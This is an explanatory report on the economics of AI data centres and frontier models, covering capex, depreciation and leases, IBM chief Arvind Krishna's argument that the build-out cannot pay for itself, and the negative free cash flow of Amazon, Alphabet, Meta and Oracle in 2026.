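# Why some large technology firms avoid heavy spending on frontier AI models and data centres

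## What firms buy when they invest in AI, and how they can do without it

Since 2023 a few technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and on frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet lead the spending. Apple, IBM, Salesforce and SAP also put AI into what they sell, but they have built few of the data centres and models behind it. Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent each held back on spending for a time.

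The four leaders expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to Charles Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). These sums are capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The heavy spenders and the rest disagree mainly about whether the spending will earn its money back, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing what the money buys and how companies account for it.

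### Buildings, power and chips

The industry measures a data centre by the electricity its computers can draw, which limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In *The finances of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

Most of that pays for computers. An earlier, somewhat higher estimate from Epoch AI, $44 billion per gigawatt, included $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, power and cooling equipment, construction labour and land. Electricity costs far less, though firms have trouble securing enough of it. It comes to roughly $0.6 billion a year under Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, machines working at 71% of capacity, and 14% more electricity for cooling and other overheads.

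The parts age at very different speeds. Alphabet's finance chief, quoted by Fitzgerald, told investors that about 65% of the company's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear with useful lives of six years, and the other 35% on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. A useful life is the number of years a firm expects to use an asset. For AI chips this estimate is disputed, and it has a large effect on yearly costs. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of its one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, but that rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

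Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, usually to rent out computing as well as for their own use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

### One chip order, bought and rented

Suppose a firm buys $10 billion of AI chips, pays on delivery, and expects to use them for five years. It earns $3 billion a year from selling what the chips produce, after electricity and other running costs.

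All $10 billion counts as capital expenditure in the first year, but accountants spread the cost over the chips' useful life because the chips will still work after that year. The yearly charge against profit, here $2 billion, is called depreciation. The firm therefore reports a profit of $1 billion every year, including the first. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it includes the full $10 billion at once and is minus $7 billion in the first year.

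The firm could instead rent the same chips as a cloud service for $2.4 billion a year. That price follows Epoch AI's model, which converts each dollar of server cost into 24 cents of yearly cost, about what a five-year loan at 6.5% would require. The rent is an ordinary running cost, so the firm has no capital expenditure and nothing to depreciate. The two cases compare as follows, before tax and interest.

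| $ billion | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying: capital expenditure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Buying: depreciation | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Buying: profit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Buying: free cash flow | −7 | 3 | 5 |
| Renting: capital expenditure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renting: rent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Renting: profit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Renting: free cash flow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

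The buyer ends up $2 billion ahead but has to tie up $10 billion. That $2 billion is roughly what the owner of the rented chips charges for tying up its own money, though a real owner would also want a margin.

When a firm keeps growing, the gap between its profit and its cash flow widens, because it places new orders before the old ones have paid for themselves. A firm that placed the same $10 billion order every year would report profits of $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion in its first three years, but free cash flow of minus $7 billion, minus $4 billion and minus $1 billion. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026).

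Renting looks safer than buying mainly because a renter may be able to stop paying when demand disappears. If the customers leave after two years and nobody wants the used chips, the buyer has taken in $6 billion on an outlay of $10 billion and is $4 billion down. A renter on a yearly contract stops paying and keeps its $1.2 billion profit. But a renter that signed for all five years still owes $7.2 billion and finishes $6 billion down, worse off than the buyer. The protection comes from the short contract, and suppliers of scarce AI computing often want long ones.

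### Promises to pay later

A purchase commitment is a signed obligation to pay for goods or computing capacity in later years. If the firm in the example had ordered its chips two years ahead, the order would not have affected its capital expenditure or profit until delivery. It would have affected free cash flow before then only if the firm had paid a deposit.

Leases on unfinished data centres work in much the same way. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) explains that a company generally records a lease as a liability only once the facility is available for use, and until then discloses the payments in the notes to its financial statements. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares this to a family whose balance sheet includes its mortgage but not the holiday house it has agreed to rent for the next five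 summers.

In August 2026, Reuters counted $1.09 trillion in leases that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had signed but that had not yet begun, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. By the end of October, the same five had committed to $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

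These totals include some contracts that run for decades and some that don't concern data centres; Amazon's and Alphabet's figures include content licences, for instance. One cannot simply add the lease figure to the companies' debts, because it is a plain sum of payments due over many years, whereas a recorded lease liability is a present value, which counts distant payments for less than near ones. Firms could also, in principle, renegotiate some of the contracts. But Axios reports that suppliers and developers borrow against these commitments, and build with the money, well before any payment falls due.

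A firm can also part-own and rent the same sites. According to Fitzgerald, Meta has a 20% share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction cost will therefore not appear in Meta's capital expenditure, but Meta will still pay for the buildings through the leases.

### Training and inference

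Data centres do two kinds of work for AI. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model. Inference is the computation needed each time someone uses it.

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a billion do. It also covers far more than the run that produces the released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. A company that already knows which ideas worked could presumably skip much of this spending, which is one reason to think that following is cheaper than leading. The cost also recurs, because a model stays at the frontier only until a better one appears.

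Spending on inference grows with use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports. If it had sold twice as much at the same margin, inference would have cost about $5.4 billion, while training would still have cost $4.1 billion. More efficient chips and software make a given piece of work cheaper every year, but according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), usage is rising faster than costs are falling, so the total bill goes up. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

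Much of the case for leaving training to others is that training costs less per user when it is spread over more users. A training bill of $4.1 billion comes to about $4 per user for a firm with a billion users and $410 per user for a firm with ten million. Inference offers no comparable saving from size, and a company that buys AI still pays for inference as part of the supplier's price.

### Four ways to offer AI without building

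The simplest way is to pay by use. The firm's software sends a request over the internet to a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the developer's model sends back an answer. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, a question and answer totalling 1,500 words would use about 2,000 tokens and cost two cents. A firm would need 120 billion such exchanges a year for its bill to match the $2.4 billion cost of renting $10 billion of chips in the earlier example. AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step, use tokens much faster than chats do. Salesforce and SAP rely heavily on this method. Its weakness is that the firm depends on a supplier that sets the price, decides when to retire a model, and may well sell a competing product.

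A larger customer can negotiate a licence for a customised model. The developer adapts one of its models to the customer's product, and the customer pays an agreed fee instead of, or on top of, a charge per token. Apple has done this with Google. The contract can let the customer run the model on servers it controls, which matters to a firm that has promised its users privacy, though someone then has to supply those servers. The developer has already paid for the basic training and can spread that cost over its other customers.

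Firms can usually use open-weight models without paying the developer a fee. The developer publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and anyone can download and run them. A firm can run the model on chips rented from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. This gives it control of the model and lets it alter the model, but it needs engineers to keep the service going and pays for the chips by the hour, even when they are idle. If the chips are busy a fifth of the time, each token costs five times what it would at full load. A company with low or uneven demand may therefore do better paying a developer by the token.

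Nobody knows exactly how common it is to run open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing, and named running open-weight models as a likely part of the rest. Much of the economic case for limiting spending depends on whether these models are good enough to replace the best closed ones, which is disputed.

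A small model can also run on the customer's own phone or laptop. The customer has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity, so an extra request costs the firm nothing, and the data can stay on the device. Memory and battery life limit the model's size, so it is useful for summarising a message or correcting a sentence but much less useful for hard questions, which the software usually has to send to a larger model elsewhere. In practice, firms combine these methods.

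### What the low spenders still spend

Firms that avoid heavy spending on AI still invest in it. IBM trains small models called Granite, and Tencent develops its own models, called Hunyuan. Apple's capital expenditure was only about $9 billion in its 2026 financial year, but its finance chief said that the company would "significantly increase our overall investments in AI", mostly through research and development, as Prior (2026) reports in *Apple's (NASDAQ: AAPL) $9 Billion Capex Bet*. Apple will count the cloud computing behind its assistant Siri as a cost of its services business, not as capital expenditure. Comparing firms on capital expenditure alone will therefore miss both Apple's research and development and its cloud computing for Siri.

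Rental obligations can be even larger. Microsoft drew attention in 2025 for holding back, but it had $329.1 billion of leases signed but not yet begun in Reuters' August 2026 count, the most of the five companies. Even the leading model developers mostly rent. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic has still committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, according to a calculation by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

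## IBM: can an AI data centre earn back its cost?

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, made the best-known case that spending on this scale cannot pay for itself. He worked through the calculation on the technology podcast *Decoder* in December 2025. His view in The Verge's full transcript, *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, is more qualified than the headlines that followed.

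### Krishna's sum

Krishna said that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion, so a company that commits to 20 or 30 gigawatts needs $1.5 trillion of capital expenditure. (At $80 billion each, even 20 gigawatts would cost $1.6 trillion.) He put the industry's announced plans at about 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion. He said there was "no way you're going to get a return on that", because $8 trillion needs "roughly $800 billion of profit just to pay for the interest". He added that the owner has to use all the equipment within five years because "at that point, you've got to throw it away and refill ...".

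The $800 billion is 10% of $8 trillion. Krishna didn't say why he chose 10%, which is well above the 6.5% in Epoch AI's cost model. It makes sense as the return that lenders and shareholders might want from a risky project.

He also said that much of the spending rests on the hope of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at almost any mental task, and on the belief that the company that achieves it will take the whole market. He put the odds that currently known methods reach AGI at "0 to 1 percent", because he thinks language models are statistical and will need some way to draw on established knowledge. People who agree on the costs can still disagree about the investment if they assign different odds to AGI. A company that spent $1.5 trillion for that prize alone would need it to be worth $150 trillion to break even at 1% odds, or $15 trillion at 10%.

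Krishna does not think AI is a bubble, though. He expects businesses to gain trillions of dollars in productivity from the current kind of model. He also defended the race for consumers. If another $50 billion buys a slightly better model that attracts 200 million more users, the cost is $250 a user, which he thought made economic sense. If ten companies compete this way, he expected two or three to win. He compared the others' position to that of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable around 2000. Many of the first investors lost money, but those who bought the assets later, at perhaps "30 cents on the dollar", could profit, so a firm that expects the same to happen with AI has a good reason to wait.

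By June 2026 his figures had grown. On another podcast, Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he put promised capacity at 125 gigawatts over the next two to three years, at a total cost of $8 trillion to $12 trillion. He said this would require close to $1 trillion of profit, and therefore $4 trillion of extra revenue even in the best case.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

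To earn back its cost, a data centre has to make enough to repay the principal as well as the interest. If a lender puts up $80 billion, collects $8 billion a year in interest for five years, and the equipment is then worthless, the lender has lost the $80 billion principal.

The usual way to work this out is the annuity formula, which also lies behind the 24 cents of yearly cost per dollar of servers in the earlier renting example. Suppose the owner borrows P at a yearly rate r and repays it in n equal yearly payments of A. A payment that falls due in t years is worth A ÷ (1 + r)^t today, and all the payments together must be worth P. Adding them up and solving for A gives:

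A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Repaying $80 billion over five years at 10% interest takes $21.1 billion a year, or 26.4 cents for each dollar borrowed. In the first year, $8 billion of that is interest and $13.1 billion reduces the debt to $66.9 billion. In the second year, interest falls to $6.7 billion, so more of the payment goes towards the debt, and the fifth payment clears it. For 100 gigawatts, the payments come to $2.1 trillion a year before electricity and staff costs, more than two and a half times Krishna's $800 billion.

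A kinder reading is that Krishna meant profit after depreciation. Spread over five years, $8 trillion of spending means $1.6 trillion of depreciation a year, so an $800 billion profit would require $2.4 trillion before depreciation. His June figures fit this reading better. Revenue of $4 trillion and profit of $1 trillion leave $3 trillion for costs, enough to cover depreciation on $8 trillion to $12 trillion.

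In another respect he set the bar too high, because he assumed the owner would throw everything away after five years, although buildings last longer. A few minutes earlier in the *Decoder* interview, he had said that only the computing equipment needs replacing by then, that concrete, steel and power plants survive, and that "the other half is useful".

Epoch AI's estimate, in which computing hardware makes up $30 billion of the $44 billion total, gives a better basis for splitting the cost. In the same proportions, Krishna's $80 billion would be about $54.5 billion of hardware and $25.5 billion of buildings, power equipment and land. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts 20, the site needs $14.4 billion a year to cover the hardware and $3 billion to cover the rest. The table compares this with the other versions, all at $80 billion per gigawatt and a 10% return.

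| What the income has to cover | Per gigawatt, each year | 100 gigawatts, each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest only (Krishna's sum) | $8 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| Everything, replaced after 5 years | $21.1 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| Epoch AI's split: hardware 5 years, the rest 20 | $17.4 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Krishna's "other half": half 5 years, half 20 | $15.3 billion | $1.5 trillion |

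The rate of return has a fairly small effect. At 6.5%, the figure for Epoch AI's split falls from $17.4 billion to $15.4 billion.

The price of a gigawatt matters far more. Krishna's figure of $80 billion is about twice Epoch AI's latest estimate of $38 billion, and he gave no breakdown to explain the difference. His June range implies $64 billion to $96 billion. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost at $8.5 billion per gigawatt, including replacement chips. For 100 gigawatts, that comes to $850 billion a year, close to what Krishna thought the interest alone would cost. If Epoch AI has the price right, the industry needs about half the yearly revenue that his assumptions imply, which is still a very large sum.

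### How long the chips keep earning

With Epoch AI's cost split, Krishna's price and a 10% return, a one-gigawatt data centre must earn $24.9 billion a year if its chips last three years and $13.2 billion if they last eight. Companies have to assume a chip lifetime in their accounts, and they have chosen different ones.

In early 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same reporting season Meta lengthened the useful life of most of its servers and networking gear to five and a half years, which reduced its reported costs for 2025. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes both changes. On $10 billion of equipment, going from six years to five raises the yearly depreciation charge from $1.67 billion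 to $2 billion, though the company pays out no extra cash.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in late 2025 that the big cloud companies were depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks each one shortens the economic life of those before it. Duprey (2026) points out in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that this argument allows for older chips keeping some commercial value.

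Cooper doesn't accept the accusation. Useful life depends on each company's own plans for an asset, so two companies that replace equipment at different speeds can both be right. A company that plans to sell its chips also depreciates only the part of the cost that it doesn't expect to get back. If one owner of a $40,000 chip expects to sell it for $16,000 after three years, the yearly charge is $8,000. If another expects to run the same chip for six years until it is worthless, the yearly charge is $6,667. The first charge is only a fifth higher, even though the useful life is half as long. A company that picks too long a life eventually has to report a loss, as may have happened to Amazon with its $920 million.

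That last safeguard works slowly, since the company reports the higher profits first. Cooper also sees a weakness in the American rules, which don't require a company to depreciate separately the parts of an asset that wear out at different speeds. The charges in the early years can therefore be too low even when the company makes its estimates honestly.

Physical wear, at least, looks like a minor problem. The *Decoder* host told Krishna that 3% to 9% of AI chips were already failing in data centres. The 9% probably comes from a Meta report on training its Llama 3 model, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Meta had counted interruptions to training, most of which a restart fixes. Operators of Delta, a research computing cluster, replaced six of 1,056 Nvidia chips over the periods Zeoli examined, or less than 1% a year. Google and Microsoft retired older Nvidia chips from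 their clouds after seven to nine years, while the chips still worked.

Demand for old chips was also strong in 2026. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, said rents for some older chips were rising. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that its computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Even Krishna said on Masters of Scale that hourly prices for AI chips had doubled in six months.

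Nvidia and Microsoft have obvious reasons to say these things. The rents are harder to dismiss, but it is less clear what they prove. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices taken during a shortage can mislead. Duprey makes a similar point about Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, whose arrival could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Rajgopal also separates depreciation from return, since a company can depreciate a chip over a sensible period and still earn less on it than its cost of capital.

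One reason is that a rival can later buy the same computing power for less. Over about five years, Krishna expects tenfold gains from each of better chips, new chip designs and software. Together these would make a thousandfold gain, though he would be satisfied with its square root, about thirtyfold. The software gains would also speed up old chips, as Nadella argues, but the hardware gains would not, and they would lower the price of an hour on an old chip.

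Zeoli thinks the dispute over how long chips last misses the point, because a chip earns most of its money early. The annuity formula assumes equal income every year. If the income from $54.5 billion of chips instead falls by 20% a year, the chips must earn $20.5 billion in the first year to return 10% over five years, compared with $14.4 billion if income stays level. Running them for eight years lowers the required first-year income only to $17.8 billion, because the extra years bring in little.

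On this evidence, Krishna is wrong that owners have to throw their chips away after five years. But if the shortage ends, chips may earn little in their last years, and five years would then be a reasonable guess for how long a chip has to earn back its cost.

### Will the industry build 100 gigawatts, and will customers pay?

The simplest reply to Krishna is that the 100 gigawatts have only been announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, compared his total with estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs. In 2025 the world's data centres used about 55 gigawatts, of which AI used 14%, or less than 8 gigawatts. Goldman Sachs thought the total could reach 84 gigawatts by 2027, an increase of 29. Krishna's later figure of 125 gigawatts in two to three years is more than four times that increase, and he called it a count of "verbal promises".

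Current spending plans give a second check. If all of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet expect to spend in 2026 went into AI data centres, it would buy nine gigawatts at Krishna's price or 19 at Epoch AI's. At that pace, the four companies would take eleven years or five to build 100 gigawatts. This is only a rough guide, because other firms build too and spending has been rising fast. At $17.4 billion each, nine gigawatts would need about $160 billion a year from customers, far less than $2 trillion. Each further year of building at that pace would add the same amount again, until the oldest chips drop out of the total.

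This reply addresses only the total. If a gigawatt of capacity has to earn $17.4 billion a year, it has to do so whether or not the other 99 are built. If fewer sites open, computing stays scarcer and each site can charge more, so cancelled projects would help the owners of finished ones.

The other reply concerns revenue. Krishna asked where $4 trillion more would come from and offered no forecast, but some of his other views suggest an answer. He expects AI to bring businesses trillions of dollars in productivity and developers to raise their prices sharply. He also said that IBM's own savings from AI would pass $5 billion in 2026, compared with its 2022 spending. However, sellers usually keep only part of the value they create. When he discussed quantum computers on *Decoder*, he accepted an estimate that the technology industry would capture 20% to 30% of the value. If the same share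 applied to AI, $4 trillion of revenue would require $13 trillion to $20 trillion of value a year, a large amount even on optimistic assumptions.

But some of the money for AI can come from what companies now spend on other things, including ordinary software and consultants. By mid-2026 companies had begun to shift this spending, and IBM was one of the first to be hurt by it.

### What IBM sells instead

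IBM had stayed out of both businesses long before Krishna made his calculation. He told *Masters of Scale* that IBM will not be a hyperscaler and does not sell foundation models, the large general-purpose models that OpenAI and Anthropic build. He admitted that IBM missed the public cloud because it couldn't fit the investment and returns into its business model. It therefore has no large cloud to fill with AI chips, unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He told *Decoder* that he would not try to compete with Google's chatbot, which then had 650 million users.

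IBM had an early success in AI when its Watson system won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson did badly as a business. Krishna blames IBM for selling it as a single sealed product and for starting with health care, where the company had little experience.

IBM now sells software, consulting and computers, especially mainframes, the large central machines on which many banks run their payments. Its Red Hat software lets a customer run the same programs on its own machines and in several clouds. Confluent, which IBM bought in 2026 for about $11 billion, supplies live business data. Customers can use IBM's watsonx software to build AI applications with its small Granite models or with models from other developers. Krishna told analysts in October that adding more models and agents will not be enough, and that the advantage will go to companies that can run AI securely and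 efficiently (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*).

The strategy depends on two predictions. Krishna expects foundation models to become commodities within about three years, so customers can switch between them at very little cost. He also expects customers to stop using the biggest models for everything, a habit he compares to taking the children to school in an 18-wheel lorry. He says smaller models cost about a hundredth as much to run. He expected this shift to happen within 24 months of June 2026, but conceded that there was "very little demand" for smaller models so far.

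IBM spends far less on buildings and equipment than the hyperscalers do. In the first half of 2026 it spent $461 million, or 1.4% of revenue, according to its July cash-flow statement (IBM, 2026). Over the same six months it spent $4.5 billion on research and development and $10.5 billion on buying other companies. It also plans to put more than $10 billion over five years into quantum computing, which has yet to earn much revenue. So IBM is willing to make expensive bets, and it borrows to do so. Its debt had reached $63.8 billion by the end of September (IBM, 2026).

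Its results through 2026 were uneven. The table draws on the two releases, with growth measured against the same quarter of 2025.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $15.9 billion | $17.2 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Revenue growth | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Software growth | 11% | 5% | 8% |
| Consulting growth | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Infrastructure growth | 15% | −7% | 4% |
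| Free cash flow | $2.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion |

The bad quarter was a direct effect of the AI boom. In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (2026), published on 14 July, Krishna explained that in the last weeks of June customers had moved money into servers, storage and memory, which were scarce and about to rise in price. Large software and mainframe deals slipped as a result, and mainframe sales fell 42%. He wrote that IBM had expected some of this shift, but not as much as occurred, and that "this quarter we faltered". IBM's shares fell 25% that day, their largest one-day fall in more than a century, according to *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升* (鲍, 2026). Axios' *This "will rattle many"* (2026) described this as part of a wider shift of company budgets from conventional software to AI tokens and data centres.

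IBM said the lost sales had only been delayed. Krishna told analysts on 22 July that about a third of the delayed business had already closed (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and S&P Global (2026) noted the same message about mainframes. Third-quarter results partly supported him. Software growth returned to 8%, but mainframe sales were still 20% lower than a year earlier.

AI accounts for about 30% of IBM's consulting revenue, or some $1.6 billion a quarter, but the total is still flat, so AI projects seem to be replacing older kinds of work. Wheatley (2026) reports in *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back* that the consulting unit's gross margin also fell from 28.9% to 27.4% between the second and third quarters.

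Krishna has a stake in the argument. Money that customers spend on AI servers or tokens may not go to IBM's software, and IBM does better if models become cheap and interchangeable. Several of his assumptions also favour his case: he uses a high price per gigawatt, treats equipment as worthless after five years, and assumes that every announced project will be built. But IBM also benefits from AI spending. Its sales of smaller servers and storage rose 37% in the second quarter and 31% in the third, partly because of the same rush for equipment. Krishna may not expect frontier models to lead to AGI, but after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, IBM committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a service that uses frontier AI to fix security flaws in open-source software.

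IBM has kept its cash flow positive by staying out of the race to build AI data centres. Its free cash flow was $3.0 billion in the third quarter, while Alphabet's was negative. Even so, 鲍 reports that by late October IBM's shares were down about 14% to 15% for the year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies was up about 13%.

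## Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle: what heavy spending did to their cash

IBM has been more cautious than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which have all recently spent more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Oracle, long known for its database software, is much smaller than the other three, but it is building data centres for AI developers on a scale that its own business cannot pay for.

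### Cash in and cash out

Amazon publishes its cash flow for twelve months at a time, so its row in the table covers a period four times as long as the other rows do.

| $ billion | Period (2026) | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending as a share of cash from operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Year to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
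| Alphabet | July to September | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Meta | July to September | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Oracle | June to August | 23.0 | 28.4 | −5.4 | 123% |

Amazon's figures come from the results it published in October (Amazon, 2026), Alphabet's from Rijo, and Meta's from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Oracle (2026) rounded its free cash flow to minus $5 billion, so the more exact figure is from Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

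Amazon's $42.4 billion outflow covers a year, not a quarter, and nearly all of it is recent. The twelve-month outflow in its previous release was only $7.6 billion (Amazon, 2026), and it grew by $34.8 billion when the summer of 2026 replaced the summer of 2025 in the total. The company still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, although the 2026 figure includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

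Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, a quarter earlier than some accounts say. That was the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). Its third-quarter cash flow makes the underlying business look weaker than it was. Operating profit rose 30%, but cash from operations fell 13% because $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, tax and unsold goods. Without that outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of this may recur, since Alphabet now sells its own AI chips (TPUs) to other firms as complete systems, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet also has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan for the year.

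Meta's quarter of negative free cash flow was its first since it went public in 2012, according to a post by the market commentator Charlie Bilello cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). A $9.9 billion legal charge cut Meta's profit in the same quarter, but it probably had little effect on cash because Meta will pay the settlement over a decade. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, which by itself explains the $12.8 billion fall in free cash flow over the same period.

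A company in this position has to draw down its savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter and bought back no shares. Meta had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June (Meta, 2026) and plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that one of Meta's filings refers to a potential need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

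### Oracle: spending more than it sells

In the quarter to August, Oracle spent about $1.47 on long-lived assets for every dollar of revenue, compared with 40 cents at Alphabet and 54 cents at Meta. Oracle's free cash flow was already minus $23.7 billion in the financial year to May, even though its operations generated $32.0 billion, a record for the company at the time. Those figures imply capital expenditure of about $55.7 billion that year. Oracle spent just over half that amount in the next quarter alone.

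The $23 billion that Oracle took in from operations in that quarter makes its finances look a little stronger than they are. It includes prepayments from customers, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with analysts. These customers give Oracle the money for chips before it buys them. Oracle receives that cash once, then owes the customers computing for years. Other customers buy the chips themselves and have Oracle run them. By May these two arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts.

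Both arrangements reduce the amount Oracle has to raise and shift some of its risk. If AI chips lose their value early, a customer that has paid for them takes much of the loss. Oracle would still have to pay for the building, the power supply and any lease. Even with this help, it sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter.

Oracle builds because it has already sold the capacity. Its backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned, reached $664 billion in August, up $209 billion in a year. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in its current financial year, so the backlog equals more than seven years of company-wide sales. Amazon's backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, most of it for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). That is about three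 years of AWS revenue at the current rate.

A backlog brings in revenue only if the customers can pay. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. If that contract still stands in full, a large part of Oracle's future revenue depends on one customer that has to keep raising money from investors. Amazon and Alphabet also sell to AI developers, but their retail and advertising businesses would keep producing cash if a developer failed to pay.

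### The fear of building too little

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of under-investing in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

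The claim depends on what an owner can do with capacity that it turns out not to need. Suppose one more gigawatt costs $17 billion a year, about what Krishna's prices imply, and brings in $25 billion a year after running costs if the owner's customers want it. The owner gains $8 billion if demand is strong and loses $17 billion if the site stands idle. With a probability p of strong demand, building pays when

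8p > 17(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 68%. On these terms, building too much is the greater risk. But if the owner can rent the unwanted gigawatt to somebody else for $12 billion a year, the loss shrinks to $5 billion, and building pays whenever p is above about 38%. The chance of losing a customer to a rival for many years lowers the threshold further.

In 2026 spare capacity was easy to sell. Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time in the quarter to August, and it renewed or resold capacity at a 20% premium, according to AlphaSense. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up". Companies outside the cloud business also found buyers, including the rocket company SpaceX, which runs AI data centres and rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under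 a contract running until May 2029, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Just Revealed Meta's "Break In Case of Emergency" AI Plan* (Phillips, 2026).

The contract also has a 90-day termination clause. If Anthropic can use it, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of that income at any moment. A more serious problem with resale as a hedge is that the price is likely to fall just when owners need to sell. A company usually has spare capacity because demand has disappointed, and its rivals then probably do too. If the resale price in the example dropped to $3 billion, building would again need odds of about 64%.

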